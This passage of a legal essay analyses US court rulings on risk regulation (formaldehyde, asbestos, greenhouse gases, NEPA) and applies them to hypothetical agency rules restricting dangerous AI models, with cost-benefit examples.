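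The CPSC had formaldehyde measurements from 1,164 insulated homes, averaging 0.08 parts per million over nine years. It also had a study in which 103 of 240 rats developed nasal cancer after breathing an average of 14.3 parts per million, roughly 180 times as much. It put both into a computer model, Global 79, which estimated that living in an insulated home for nine years added a cancer risk of 0 to 51 in a million.

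The court rejected both sets of data as a basis for the model. People had complained about the insulation in 827 of the homes, so the sample did not represent average homes, and the CPSC had not tested a random sample. The rat study was too small to support a precise prediction for humans. "To make precise estimates, precise data are required", the court wrote. It also found the evidence that the gas irritated people's eyes and throats inadequate, because the complaints showed that the problem was real but not how likely it was.

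The court's objection to the homes is convincing, because the CPSC never explained why it relied on them. Its objection to the rats is weaker. The court said that 20 more or fewer cancers would have changed the result drastically, but it showed no calculation, and 20 is only about a fifth of 103. The court also treated the estimate as more exact than it was, since the CPSC had given an upper limit and a range that included zero. The CPSC asked for a rehearing, citing factual and legal errors, but the ruling stood.

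Another court was more willing to accept a model based on rats. Environmental Law Reporter's *Public Citizen Health Research Group v. Tyson* describes how OSHA used one to regulate ethylene oxide, a toxic gas. The court accepted the model's assumption that no level of exposure was free of risk, because substantial evidence supported it.

### Why the outcomes differed

Much of the difference came from the statutes. The words "will endanger" allowed the EPA to act before it had proof, while OSHA had to show that a standard was necessary for safety and the CPSC had to find an "unreasonable" risk. Congress had also told courts to require "substantial evidence" in the OSHA and CPSC cases, a stricter test than the arbitrary-and-capricious standard that applied to the EPA and the NRC.

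The agencies also differed in how well their claims matched their evidence. The EPA claimed only a significant risk and supported it in several independent ways. The NRC acknowledged what might go wrong and explained why it was using its assumption anyway. OSHA never made the finding the plurality thought the statute required, and the CPSC based a numerical estimate on data that could support only a general warning. Like the *State Farm* test, these rulings required an agency to do more than say the matter was uncertain.

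The size of the intervention may also have mattered. The EPA reduced lead in steps and the NRC's table served a limited purpose, while the CPSC banned a product outright.

### Finding that an AI model may be dangerous

Suppose Congress lets an agency restrict dangerous AI models, and the agency finds that a new model may have crossed a dangerous-capability threshold because it may be able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon. Nobody has been hurt yet, and the evidence might be a set of written tests, a small trial comparing novices with and without the model, and the opinions of biologists.

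This finding could probably meet the *Ethyl* standard if the statute referred to endangering the public. Like the EU's precautionary principle, that standard allows action before full proof. A biological attack could be so severe that a fairly low probability would be enough. The agency would still have to explain why it believed the trial's results if, for example, the written tests suggested that the model was harmless.

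The *Benzene* standard would be harder to meet, partly because Stevens's examples concern one person's odds of dying. If a model creates a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of an attack that would kill a million Americans, the expected toll is 100 deaths a year, but each American's yearly risk is only about 1 in 3.4 million. That risk falls in the wide gap between his examples. The agency could argue that a risk to so many people at once is significant, but the plurality opinion offers little support for that argument.

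The agency also could not presume that every highly capable model is dangerous until its developer proves otherwise, unless the statute said so. Stevens noted that Congress had sometimes placed the burden of proof on those defending a substance. A law that required developers to submit a safety case could likewise place the burden on them, and the agency would then only have to explain why the developer's argument was unconvincing.

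*Gulf South* is a warning against converting such evidence into a precise probability of catastrophe. Testing a model with its safeguards removed is a little like giving rats a very high dose, because it shows what the model can do but not how often ordinary users will get that help. Reports of misuse, like the data from the complaint homes, are not a random sample. The agency would do better to report what it measured and give a range for the risk. It could also rerun many tests on the model as customers use it. That would take far less time than repeating a two-year rat study, so a court would want to know why the agency hadn't done it.

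*Baltimore Gas* would help the agency most with forecasts, such as how soon attackers will get round the safeguards. A finding that only triggered further testing would be easier to defend than one that banned the model. Under *Vermont Yankee*, a court could not give the developer a right to cross-examine the government's testers if the law did not provide one. But the deference in *Baltimore Gas* could also protect an agency that approved the model assuming its safeguards would never fail, provided the agency disclosed its doubts and explained why it was setting them aside.

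## Asbestos: how economic analysis brought down a safety ban

By the 1980s few scientists doubted that asbestos kills. They attributed between 3,300 and 12,000 cancers a year in the United States to it, nearly all fatal. The EPA banned most asbestos products in 1989, but in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA* (1991) the Fifth Circuit ruled against the agency, largely because it had not shown that the ban was worth its cost or that a less strict rule would not be enough.

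### Ten years and 45,000 pages

The Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 let the EPA restrict a chemical already on the market if it posed an "unreasonable risk", but the agency had to protect people adequately "using the least burdensome requirements". The Act listed seven kinds of measure, including bans, limits on quantity and warning labels. It also required the EPA to consider a chemical's benefits, the availability of substitutes and the economic consequences of a rule. Courts had to check that substantial evidence supported the rule, a stricter test that also applied to OSHA and the CPSC.

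The EPA announced in 1979 that it was investigating asbestos. A panel reviewed more than 100 studies, and the agency concluded that no level of exposure was safe. It proposed restrictions in 1986 and issued the final rule in July 1989. The ban had three stages: flooring, roofing felt and clothing in 1990, most brakes in 1993, and pipe, shingles, coatings and replacement brakes in 1996. The EPA expected it to prevent 202 deaths by 2000, or 148 after discounting, at a cost of $450 million to $800 million.

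Critics of the Act later cited the 45,000-page record as proof that no amount of analysis would satisfy a court. *Unreasonable Risk* (Rothschild, 2023) uses the EPA's internal papers to show that the main cause of delay during that decade was the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House budget office, rather than the analysis. After lobbying by the asbestos industry, OMB held the rule back and pressed the EPA to leave the problem to OSHA. It gave way only after a congressional investigation. EPA officials also objected on principle to putting a price on a life, and they ended up with a detailed account of the ban's cost to industry but little detail on whom it would save.

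### The court's arithmetic

The judges took the EPA's own figures for each product and divided the cost by the number of lives saved. Banning asbestos-cement pipe would save three lives over 13 years and cost $128 million to $227 million, depending on the price of substitutes:

- $128 million ÷ 3 ≈ $43 million per life
- $227 million ÷ 3 ≈ $76 million per life

Banning shingles would save 0.32 lives, a figure that adds up many people's small reductions in risk, and cost $23 million to $34 million:

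- $23 million ÷ 0.32 ≈ $72 million per life
- $34 million ÷ 0.32 ≈ $106 million per life

Judge Jerry Smith wrote that the EPA's willingness to defend such sums made its economic review "meaningless". He added in a footnote that, over the same period, swallowed toothpicks would kill more than twice as many people as the bans on pipe, shingles and roof coatings would save.

The rule as a whole looks much better than the bans on these two products. Its total cost comes to between $2 million and $5 million per life saved, which is within the range of $400,000 to $7 million that the EPA's 1983 guidelines gave for the value of a life. Brakes and similar products accounted for nearly three-quarters of the expected deaths, and banning them was comparatively cheap. The judges said they would have been tempted to uphold that part of the ban if the industry had disputed only the figures.

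They rejected it because the EPA had not studied whether replacement brakes without asbestos would cause more crashes, although a report it had commissioned raised the question. The ban on asbestos pipe had a similar problem. The most likely substitute was PVC, and the EPA had estimated in another proceeding that PVC plants might cause up to 20 cancer deaths a year.

### What the statute required

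The court's main objection was that the EPA had not analysed any measure milder than a ban. The agency had compared no further regulation with a world without asbestos, and its five options were all bans with different dates. The judges wanted it to start with the mildest measure, work out the costs and benefits, and consider a stricter one only if that measure fell short.

The words "least burdensome" call for a comparison like this, but the court went further than the text. It treated the Act's list of measures as ranked from harshest to mildest. The Act doesn't rank them, and the last item includes making manufacturers buy back a product, which could easily cost them more than the warning labels listed earlier. The court also said that the ban could not stand if "any other regulation" would achieve an acceptable risk. Rothschild thinks the judges were right to ask for alternatives but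 calls this demand absurd, because agencies normally compare three or four alternatives.

Discounting had less support in the statute, which does not mention it. Discounting means counting a future benefit for less than an immediate one. At 3 per cent a year, the rate the EPA used, a death prevented in 30 years counts as 1 ÷ 1.03³⁰ ≈ 0.41 of a death prevented today. At the 10 per cent that OMB had wanted, it counts as 0.06. The EPA dated the benefit to when a worker would have breathed in the fibres. The court wanted it dated to when the illness would have appeared, often decades later, which would have reduced the benefits further. The judges argued that the EPA should discount benefits consistently because it had discounted costs, and they offered the point as guidance for a new rule.

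The EPA also counted the deaths prevented only up to 2000 and treated all later ones as "unquantified benefits". A 20-year-old starting work at the time of the ruling would still have been at risk after 2030. The court said that unquantified benefits could tip the balance in a close case but were never meant as "a trump card".

This was a fair criticism of the asbestos rule, because the EPA could have counted over a longer period without much difficulty. But the Act offers less support for the criticism as a general principle. The judges accepted that Congress had not required a full cost-benefit analysis, and a House committee wrote in 1976 that the EPA need not put a monetary value on risks.

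Another objection had a firm basis in the statute, which gave the industry a right to cross-examine witnesses on important disputed facts. After the hearings closed, the EPA added exposure estimates based on similar jobs. These raised the expected benefits by more than a third, and the expected number of lives saved by banning gaskets rose from about 7 to 32. Nobody outside the agency had been able to challenge the estimates, much as the fish smokers in *Nova Scotia* could not challenge studies they had never seen.

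A better calculation of the benefits might have saved part of the ban. At $3.7 million per life and a 3 per cent discount rate, Rothschild values the 202 prevented deaths at about $330 million, still less than the lowest estimate of the cost. She argues that the benefits would have exceeded the costs if the EPA had counted more of the people exposed, including the general public. That is plausible, but the evidence for those additional benefits was weaker. The National Academy of Sciences had estimated the risk to the public and warned against treating its figures as definitive. The ban on pipe would have failed on almost any count, because at $3.7 million per life it would have had to save about 35 people, instead of three, to justify its cost.

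### After the ruling

The court sent the rule back to the EPA, which never reissued it and did not try to ban another existing chemical under the Act for the next 25 years. EPA officials told congressional auditors that the ruling was the reason. Rothschild thinks that politics mattered more and that the ruling was a convenient excuse.

Congress amended the Act in 2016. It removed the words "least burdensome" and barred the EPA from considering cost when deciding whether a risk is unreasonable. The agency now considers cost only at the next stage, when it chooses the restrictions. In exchange, Democrats agreed to let federal decisions override many state rules on chemicals. Rothschild considers this a bad bargain because the cost test was not the reason the ban failed.

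In March 2024 the EPA used the amended Act to ban the remaining uses of chrysotile, the only type of raw asbestos that companies were known to import. Chemical industry groups challenged the rule in court as too strict, while a steelworkers' union and public health groups challenged it as too weak. *asbestos ban under fire* (2025) reports that the industry's briefs still relied on the 1991 ruling and its "least burdensome" test. The EPA asked the court to pause the case while it reconsidered the rule, but dropped that plan in July 2025 (Bloomberg Law, *EPA Backs Off Plan to Revamp Chrysotile Asbestos Phase Out Rule*, 2025). The campaign group ADAO (2026), one of the challengers, reports that the government's lawyer warned the judges in June 2026 that if the agency could not ban even asbestos, it was hard to see which chemical it could ban.

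In *Texas Chemistry Council v. EPA* (2026), decided on 19 November, the Fifth Circuit did not rule on the merits. It dismissed every challenge because no challenger had properly shown that the rule injured its members, so the ban stands. Gelman (2026), in *No Standing, Asbestos Ban Stands*, points out that it is the first asbestos ban under the Act to survive an appeal, and that the same court struck down the earlier one.

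It may have been lucky, because two months before, other judges of that court had unanimously vacated a rule on methylene chloride, a solvent. The rule had prohibited 40 of the solvent's 53 uses (Jones, 2026, *Methylene Chloride Ruling Limits EPA Rule*). The court also vacated the EPA's finding that the solvent posed an unreasonable risk (Bergeson, 2026, *Appellate Court Grants Industry Petitioners’ Petition for Review*). Deleting "least burdensome" has evidently not made bans safe from challenge.

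### Board elections and power plants

Courts have also struck down rules over their economic analysis where the statute said much less about cost. In *Business Roundtable v. SEC* (2011), the D.C. Circuit vacated a rule that required companies to include large shareholders' board candidates in their voting papers. The SEC had to consider the rule's effect on "efficiency, competition, and capital formation". It had discussed these at length, but the court faulted it for not estimating what companies would spend on opposing the candidates and for relying on weak studies of whether such contests improve a company's performance.

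*Michigan v. EPA* (2015) concerned mercury and other toxic pollutants from power plants, which the EPA had to regulate if it found this "appropriate and necessary". The agency made that finding on health grounds and considered cost only later, when it set the limits. It estimated that the limits would cost $9.6 billion a year, and that the benefits it could price from reducing the toxic pollutants themselves were only $4 million to $6 million a year. The limits would also cut soot, which brought the total estimated benefits to at least $37 billion. But the EPA had not relied on the soot reductions when it decided to regulate, so under the Chenery rule the Supreme Court did not rely on them either. Five justices held that "appropriate" requires some attention to cost, though the agency need not put a price on every benefit. The four dissenters thought that considering cost at the later stage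 was enough. Rothschild sees the EPA's choice as the same strategic mistake it had made with asbestos.

*Michigan* is the easiest of the three rulings to defend, because it required the agency only to consider cost before deciding to regulate. *Business Roundtable* is the hardest, because a duty to "consider" efficiency does not obviously require an agency to quantify it. The law professors Jonathan Masur and Eric Posner, whom Rothschild quotes, write that scholars agree the courts "went too far" in both the asbestos and the SEC cases. But she counts Masur and Posner among the few who have praised the asbestos ruling.

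### Do cost-benefit duties discipline regulators?

The asbestos figures are a good argument for such duties. Without them, few people would have noticed that the pipe ban cost at least five times as much per life saved as the gasket ban, which cost $6 million to $8 million per life. An agency that has to look at substitutes is also less likely to replace one carcinogen with another. The EPA reviewed 15 of its analyses in the 1980s and found that they had cost $685,000 on average, about 0.1 per cent of the minimum five-year cost of a major rule. The agency could take full account of the results in only 6 of the 15 rules, because many environmental statutes limit which costs and benefits it may consider.

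The opposing argument is that these duties favour whatever people can count. Companies can usually say what a rule will cost them. To count the benefits, an agency needs to know how many people a given dose will harm, and for many chemicals nobody knows. Asbestos was unusual because the data were excellent.

A later cut in leaded petrol shows how far this can distort the result. OMB cited that rule as a model for asbestos because the EPA had calculated net benefits of $34.7 billion. But according to Rothschild, the rule passed the test only because less lead reduced car maintenance costs. The health benefits that the EPA could price, all of them in children, would not have been enough on their own.

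The treatment of benefits left out of the count is a bigger problem than the counting itself. *Michigan* lets an agency explain in words why an unpriced benefit matters, while the asbestos ruling allows this only when the quantified costs and benefits are already close.

### A catastrophe without an agreed probability

A law with the 1976 wording would put an AI regulator in a difficult position. Suppose a safeguard would cost frontier developers $2 billion a year and halve the yearly chance of an AI-assisted attack that kills 100,000 people. Suppose also that experts' estimates of that chance range from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100,000, and that the regulator values a life at $10 million.

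| Yearly chance of an attack | Expected lives saved per year | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 500 | $4 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 50 | $40 million |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.5 | $4 billion |

The safeguard is a bargain in the first row, about as expensive as the pipe ban in the second, and indefensible in the third. The Fifth Circuit multiplied the severity of an injury by its likelihood and weighed the result against the burden of regulation, but here nobody can say how likely the attack is. If the regulator left the attack unquantified, it would have $2 billion of costs and no counted benefits, and the safeguard would clearly fail that test. If it simply chose 1 in 100, it would conflict with *Gulf South*, in which the same court demanded precise data for precise estimates.

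The regulator could instead calculate the break-even probability. The attack would cost 100,000 × $10 million = $1 trillion, so halving a yearly chance *p* is worth *p* × $500 billion, which equals $2 billion when *p* is 1 in 250. The regulator could then use test results and near misses to explain why it thinks the true chance is higher. This would probably meet the standard in *Michigan*. It might even satisfy the asbestos court, which left room for benefits that an agency cannot quantify after its best attempt.

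The regulator would still have to cost the alternatives. If limiting the model to vetted users cost $200 million and removed 40 per cent of the risk, it would save 400 lives a year at the 1-in-100 estimate, for $500,000 each. The full safeguard would save 100 more for an extra $1.8 billion, or $18 million each. If a life is valued at $10 million, the stricter measure would not be worth the extra money even on the most pessimistic estimate. The regulator would want to know this before a developer's lawyers raised it in court. However, the 40 per cent might be as much of a guess as the 1 in 100.

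A different burden of proof could reverse the outcome. Rothschild prefers the European approach to chemicals, which requires the industry to show that a substance's benefits outweigh its harms. Under a similar law for AI, a developer that wanted to release the model without the safeguard would have to show that the chance of an attack was below 1 in 250, and the experts' disagreement would count against the developer.

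## Greenhouse gases: refusing to act, acting and reversing

After the asbestos ruling, the EPA went 25 years without trying to ban another existing chemical. Inaction can leave people as exposed as a bad decision would, but it is harder to challenge in court because an agency that has decided nothing has usually given no reasons and compiled no record. The dispute over greenhouse gases from American cars tested what courts can do about inaction. The EPA refused to regulate the gases in 2003, found them dangerous in 2009 and withdrew that finding in 2026.

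### Refusing to enforce and refusing to make a rule

In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the FDA to stop states from using drugs it had never approved for that purpose. The FDA refused, and the Supreme Court held that judges could not review the refusal. The APA exempts decisions from review when the law commits them to an agency's discretion, and Justice Rehnquist presumed that a decision not to enforce is one of them. An agency can't pursue every violation, so it has to weigh its budget, its chances of winning and its other priorities. A refusal also doesn't coerce anyone, and it resembles a prosecutor's choice not to bring charges.

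Challengers can overcome the presumption if Congress specified when the agency must enforce. The Court did not decide what would happen if an agency adopted a policy so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. Justice Marshall agreed that the prisoners should lose but rejected the presumption, arguing that inaction can harm people as much as action. He would have reviewed the FDA's reasons and upheld them.

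Courts review an agency's refusal to make a rule, though very deferentially. The APA lets any interested person petition for a rule, and an agency that denies the petition must briefly state its grounds. The Supreme Court later explained how these denials differ from refusals to enforce, the subject of *Heckler*. They are less frequent, more likely to depend on a point of law, and accompanied by a public explanation.

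### The petition of 1999

Nineteen private organisations petitioned the EPA in October 1999 to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars. Under section 202 of the Clean Air Act, the agency "shall" set standards for any air pollutant from new vehicles that, in its administrator's judgement, contributes to air pollution "which may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". Congress adopted that wording in 1977, after *Ethyl*, so that the EPA would not have to wait for proof of harm.

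The EPA received more than 50,000 comments and denied the petition in September 2003. It said that the Act gave it no power to address climate change, and that using the power would be unwise even if it had it. It argued that the link between human emissions and warming was not certain, that President George W. Bush preferred voluntary programmes and research, and that rules for American cars might make it harder for him to persuade developing countries to cut their emissions.

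Massachusetts and other challengers sued, and won *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007) by five votes to four. They first had to show standing, meaning a concrete injury that the EPA had helped to cause and that a court could help to remedy. Justice Stevens held that Massachusetts was injured because it was losing coastal land it owned to the rising sea. He gave the state "special solicitude" because it was protecting its own territory and because Congress had created a right to challenge such denials. American vehicles produced about 6 per cent of the world's carbon dioxide emissions, and he thought it enough that regulating them would slow the growth in global emissions. Chief Justice Roberts, in dissent, thought the link between new American cars and the loss of Massachusetts coast was far too speculative.

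Stevens then held that greenhouse gases are air pollutants under the Act and that the EPA could regulate them. The agency's other reasons for not doing so, such as foreign policy and a preference for voluntary programmes, failed because they had nothing to do with the question in the statute, which was whether the gases endanger people. The EPA could decline to act if it found that they did not, or if it reasonably explained why it could not or would not decide. If the science was too uncertain for a judgement, the EPA "must say so".

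Justice Scalia objected that the statute specifies what the EPA must do once it makes a judgement, but does not list the acceptable reasons for delaying one. That is a fair reading of the words, but it would let an agency avoid a mandatory duty indefinitely by never deciding whether the duty applied.

### When the agency never answers

The ruling required a reasoned answer but set no deadline. The New York Times reported in 2008 that EPA staff had emailed a draft finding of danger to the White House in December 2007, and that officials there declined to open it. In 2008 the states asked the D.C. Circuit to make the EPA respond to the ruling, and the court refused.

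Courts can order an agency to take action that it has "unreasonably delayed". The usual test comes from *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984), known as *TRAC*, in which consumer groups complained that the FCC had spent years on whether AT&T owed its customers refunds. The D.C. Circuit listed six factors:

- the time an agency takes must follow a "rule of reason";
- a timetable in the statute may help to define what is reasonable;
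- delay is less tolerable when health and welfare are at stake than in economic regulation;
- a court should consider what more important work the agency would have to put off;
- it should also consider whose interests the delay harms, and how badly;
- it need not find that the agency acted improperly.

The FCC had by then promised dates, so the court ordered progress reports and kept the case open. The fourth factor gives agencies their best defence, since almost every agency has more work than staff. But petitioners sometimes win. In 2004 the D.C. Circuit gave the federal energy regulator 45 days to answer a petition about dams and endangered fish, which it had left unanswered for more than six years. The order required only an answer, so the regulator could still deny the petition.

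Challengers have a stronger case when the statute itself requires the rule. The D.C. Circuit is now considering a claim by two environmental groups that the EPA has violated the Clean Air Act by declining for 25 years to set standards for all types of incinerator, according to Law360's *DC Circ. To Decide If EPA Needs Stricter Incineration Rules*.

### The finding of 2009

Under President Obama, the EPA made the judgement it had avoided. It divided the question in two and, on danger, found that six greenhouse gases were together the largest human cause of climate change. It relied mainly on large reviews of the research by the UN's climate panel, a federal research programme and the National Research Council. The reviews linked warming to illness and death from heat, poor air quality and extreme weather, and to damage to coasts, farming and water supplies.

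On contribution, it used 2005 emissions data to estimate that the vehicles it could regulate produced 4.3 per cent of the world's annual greenhouse gas emissions. It conceded that it would normally expect a larger share for a local pollution problem. But no single source dominates climate change, so it reasoned that "contributors must do their part" even if their shares are small.

The EPA's replies to comments filled 11 volumes. Industry groups and several states still sued, and in *Coalition for Responsible Regulation v. EPA* (2012) the D.C. Circuit rejected every objection to the finding. The challengers argued that the EPA should have weighed the costs of regulation and people's ability to adapt, but the court held that under *Massachusetts* these were irrelevant to whether the gases were dangerous. The challengers also complained that the EPA had handed its judgement to the UN panel.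 The court replied that an agency may rely on published syntheses of research and need not "re-prove the existence of the atom". It cited *Ethyl* in holding that remaining uncertainty did not defeat a precautionary finding, and it did not require the EPA to name the exact concentration at which the gases become dangerous. The Supreme Court declined to review this part of the ruling.

### The reversal of 2026

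On 12 February 2026 the EPA withdrew the finding and repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for vehicles, back to the 2012 model year. The EPA's *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026) argues that Section 202 covers only pollution that harms people through local or regional exposure. It supports this reading with the major questions doctrine, under which an agency needs clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. The Supreme Court used that doctrine in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022) to stop the EPA from requiring a shift away from coal-fired electricity. A brief from Senator Cruz's office (2026) argues that the EPA's use of the doctrine preserves Congress's role as lawmaker.

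The obvious obstacle is *Massachusetts*, where the Court held that "EPA has the statutory authority to regulate the emission of such gases" from new vehicles and rejected much the same argument about climate change that the agency is making now. The EPA responds by distinguishing "air pollutant", which the Act defines broadly and the Court interpreted, from "air pollution", which the Act leaves undefined. The distinction exists in the text, but on the EPA's reading the Court in 2007 confirmed a power that the agency could never lawfully use for the petitioners' purpose. The EPA also relies on *Loper Bright*, although the Court said in that case that earlier interpretations of statutes should stay in place. The agency's best hope may be that the Supreme Court changes its mind. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Endangerment Rollback Primed for Lengthy Legal Road Ahead* (2026) reports that analysts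 think the dispute is almost certain to reach a Supreme Court that "looks much different" from the one that decided *Massachusetts*.

The August 2025 proposal had also argued that climate science was too uncertain to support the finding. It drew on a report by the Climate Working Group, five outside scientists recruited by the Department of Energy. In January 2026 a federal court ruled that the group had broken a law requiring open meetings, open records and fair balance. The EPA dropped the scientific argument from the final rule, so under the Chenery rule its lawyers can't bring it back in court. But the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *Eliminating the Foundation* (2026) points out that the repeal still depends on the scientific conclusion that vehicle emissions are too small to matter.

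The EPA's choice of grounds affects what a later administration could do. A new administrator can revisit a scientific judgement when the evidence changes, but if the courts agree that the EPA never had the power, only Congress can grant it. *GHG Emission Standards Face Clean Air Act Tests* (Jones, 2026) reports that the agency has already extended this argument about its power, proposing in September 2026 to withdraw its 2015 findings on power plants. Industry may not gain as much as it hopes, since the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program thinks a narrow reading of the Act could expose companies to nuisance suits over the same emissions.

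### Is regulating cars futile?

The EPA's separate, practical argument is that the standards achieve nothing worth their cost. Its modelling compares the world with and without American vehicle emissions:

| Scenario | Warming avoided by 2050 | Warming avoided by 2100 |
|---|---|---|
| Standards kept (about half of emissions cut) | 0.007°C | 0.019°C |
| All US vehicle emissions eliminated | 0.013°C | 0.037°C |

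The figures for full elimination appear in Mondaq's *EPA Rescinds Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding*. Those for the standards come from passages of the rule quoted in Menton's *D.C. Circuit Endangerment Finding Litigation* (2026). Menton, a blogger who supports the repeal, cannot think of any argument that such amounts matter. He also puts the avoided sea-level rise at less than a millimetre by 2100, but the rule's central estimate is 7 millimetres, and its range extends above 20 millimetres.

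Courts have accepted versions of the argument that a regulator should not dismiss a source of emissions just because its share is small. If the world's emissions were divided into 23 sources of 4.3 per cent each, a regulator could dismiss regulating each one as futile, although together they account for nearly all the human contribution. Judge Wright made this point about lead in *Ethyl*, and Stevens made it again when he wrote that regulators usually solve large problems in steps. The EPA can partly answer this argument. Stevens was discussing who may sue, and the Court expressly left open whether policy concerns could affect what the agency did after finding a danger.

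The EPA's choice of measure is also open to criticism. The agency wrote that the proper test was harm to health and welfare, but it used temperature and sea level as stand-ins because the harms have many causes. A change of a hundredth of a degree is smaller than a thermometer's margin of error, but the harm is not necessarily negligible when the change affects billions of people for decades.

### The analysis nobody had seen

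The challengers object on procedural grounds that the EPA changed its futility analysis after public comments closed in September 2025. In a motion of 29 July 2026, which Menton quotes, many of them said that the EPA had relied on the Climate Working Group's report in the proposal, but replaced it in the final rule with an analysis built on "previously undisclosed methodologies, data, assumptions, and inputs". A final rule must be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposal, so that people can tell what to comment on, and the challengers argue that this one was not.

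The EPA's proposal, however, had already called regulation futile, and according to the rule, commenters submitted climate modelling that the agency then confirmed with its own. Agencies would have little reason to read comments if they could never improve their analysis in response. Still, if the final figures depended on inputs that only the EPA had, critics were in the same position as the fish smokers in *Nova Scotia*. Menton replies that the 33-page motion offers no rival model showing a larger effect. That is relevant to whether the error made any difference, but a rival model is a lot to ask of people who were seeking a chance to examine the EPA's.

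The Clean Air Act's limit on late objections, which divided the justices in *Ohio v. EPA*, complicates the challengers' case. If the grounds for an objection arose after the comment period, the objector must first ask the EPA to reconsider. The agency must reopen the matter if the objection is centrally relevant and was impracticable to raise in time. Health and environmental groups and 24 state attorneys general petitioned for reconsideration in April 2026. The EPA had not decided the petitions by late July, so the challengers asked the D.C. Circuit to pause the case for 30 days. Menton saw this as a delaying tactic.

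The court refused on 5 October, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Health Association v. EPA* (2026). It also refused a request from young people in a related case to suspend the repeal, which had taken effect on 20 April. It gave the parties 30 days to propose a format for their main briefs, and has not yet ruled on whether the repeal is lawful.

The judges who hear the main arguments will also decide what belongs in the record. Some challengers want the EPA to add its responses to comments as they stood when it announced the rule, alongside the version it finished afterwards. Comparing the two could show whether the agency had answered its critics before it decided. The dispute over the record may not matter, though, because the EPA presented its grounds as independent of each other, and a court that accepts its reading of the statute need not examine the model.

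### An AI regulator that does nothing

Suppose Congress told an agency to set safeguards for any AI model that, in its judgement, may reasonably be anticipated to endanger the public, and the agency set none. A group of biologists could petition for a rule and attach tests in which a model helped novices plan a biological weapon. The agency would have to answer, and under *Massachusetts* it could not simply say that it preferred voluntary commitments from the companies, or that a rule would weaken the president's position in talks with China. It could say that the tests were too uncertain to support a judgement, but other scientists could then check that reason against the tests, and the denial would be on file if an attack followed.

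All of this depends on the word "shall" and a stated trigger in the statute. If the statute said only that the agency "may" set safeguards, the agency could give many more reasons for declining, including its workload. A petition for a rule would also not help against a regulator that had good rules but did not enforce them. If the regulator ignored one developer's violation, courts would normally not review that decision under *Heckler*.

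Standing could be a problem too. Massachusetts could point to the coast it was already losing, whereas a future AI catastrophe is a risk shared by everyone that has not yet injured anyone. A state whose hospitals had already suffered an AI-assisted cyberattack would have a better claim to standing than a citizen worried about the next model.

Time is the most serious limit. More than ten years passed between the 1999 petition and the 2009 finding, and AI developers now replace their best models within months. By the time a court ordered an answer, the model in the petition would be obsolete. A petition about a type of capability would stay relevant longer than one about a named model. A statute could also set a deadline for answering, which would strengthen a claim under *TRAC* as well. California already gives its state agencies 30 days to deny a petition for a regulation in writing, with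 reasons, or schedule a public hearing.

The regulator might also argue that restricting American models would be futile because users would turn to foreign ones. The reply that succeeded for emissions is weaker here. Each tonne of carbon dioxide adds to the warming, so any cut helps a little. Dangerous instructions do not add up in the same way, and if one capable model is free to download, filtering all the others may stop few determined attackers. A regulator could reasonably refuse a petition on that ground, but it would need evidence that the free model was as capable as the restricted ones, and would have to show that evidence to the petitioners.

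## Environmental impact statements: a duty to study without a duty to choose safety

Under the Clean Air Act, the EPA had to set standards once it judged that a pollutant from new cars was dangerous. The National Environmental Policy Act (NEPA), which President Nixon signed on 1 January 1970, requires only that a federal agency study the environmental harm a project would cause and publish the study. The agency may then approve the project anyway. Governments have copied this kind of study, the environmental impact statement, in fields from privacy to policing, and some scholars want a version for AI.

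### From proposal to decision

NEPA requires a statement when an agency proposes a "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. A private pipeline or ski resort counts if it needs a federal permit. Agencies handle most proposals through shorter reviews, and full statements make up only about 1 per cent of their NEPA analyses, according to the Council on Environmental Quality (2025), a White House office that the Act created. For the rest, an agency has traditionally gone through these stages:

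1. It publishes a notice of intent and asks which effects and alternatives it should study.
2. It writes a draft. The 1970 Act required the draft to cover the project's effects, any harm that nobody could avoid, alternatives, the balance between short-term use and long-term productivity, and any resources the project would commit irreversibly.
3. It sends the draft to other agencies and the public for comment.
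4. It compares the alternatives, normally including doing nothing, in the light of the comments.
5. It publishes a final statement, in which it answers the comments and discusses serious opposing views.
6. It issues a record of decision.

Much of this sequence came from the council's regulations rather than the Act. The Regulatory Transparency Project, a critic of the process, blames those regulations for burdens far beyond the statute's text.

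### Calvert Cliffs: the duty gets teeth

The first major test involved the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which licensed nuclear plants. Before NEPA, the AEC said it had no power to consider any environmental harm except radiation. It took 11 months to adopt rules for applying the new Act, and opponents of a plant on Chesapeake Bay in Maryland challenged the rules. Judge Wright, who later wrote the *Ethyl* opinion on leaded petrol, ruled against the AEC in July 1971. A congressman had the opinion printed in the Congressional Record's *Extensions of Remarks* (1971).

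Under the AEC's rules, its staff wrote an environmental statement for each plant, but the board that ruled on the licence could ignore it unless someone raised an environmental objection. Wright said this made "a mockery of the Act", since officials could comply by passing the statement along unopened. He thought it unrealistic to expect an opponent with enough information, energy and money to turn up every time, so the board had to examine the statement whether or not anyone objected.

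The AEC also accepted certificates from other agencies that a plant met their pollution standards, without investigating further. Wright answered that a plant can meet a water standard and still do considerable damage. Someone has to weigh that damage against the plant's benefits, and only the agency licensing the whole project can do so.

His third main objection was that, for plants already under construction, the AEC would collect environmental reports but wouldn't consider changing the design until the owner applied to operate the finished plant. By then, changes might cost so much that the AEC would probably accept the harm. Wright told it to consider changes earlier, and to think seriously about halting construction while it did.

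He was much more cautious about letting courts review outcomes. He wrote that they probably could not reverse a decision on its merits unless the agency had balanced competing interests arbitrarily or clearly given the environment too little weight.

### Robertson: uninformed but not unwise

The Supreme Court later made clear how little NEPA controls what an agency decides. The case began in 1978, when a company applied to build a ski resort on Sandy Butte, a mountain in Washington State. The Forest Service's statement, with almost 150 pages of text and 12 appendices, compared five options, from no resort to 16 lifts for 10,500 skiers at a time. The state's game department warned that the local population of more than 30,000 mule deer could fall by over half. The Forest Service estimated a possible loss of 15 per cent, mostly from building on private land nearby, but its statement also summarised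 the department's view. The Forest Service then approved the second-largest option, for 8,200 skiers.

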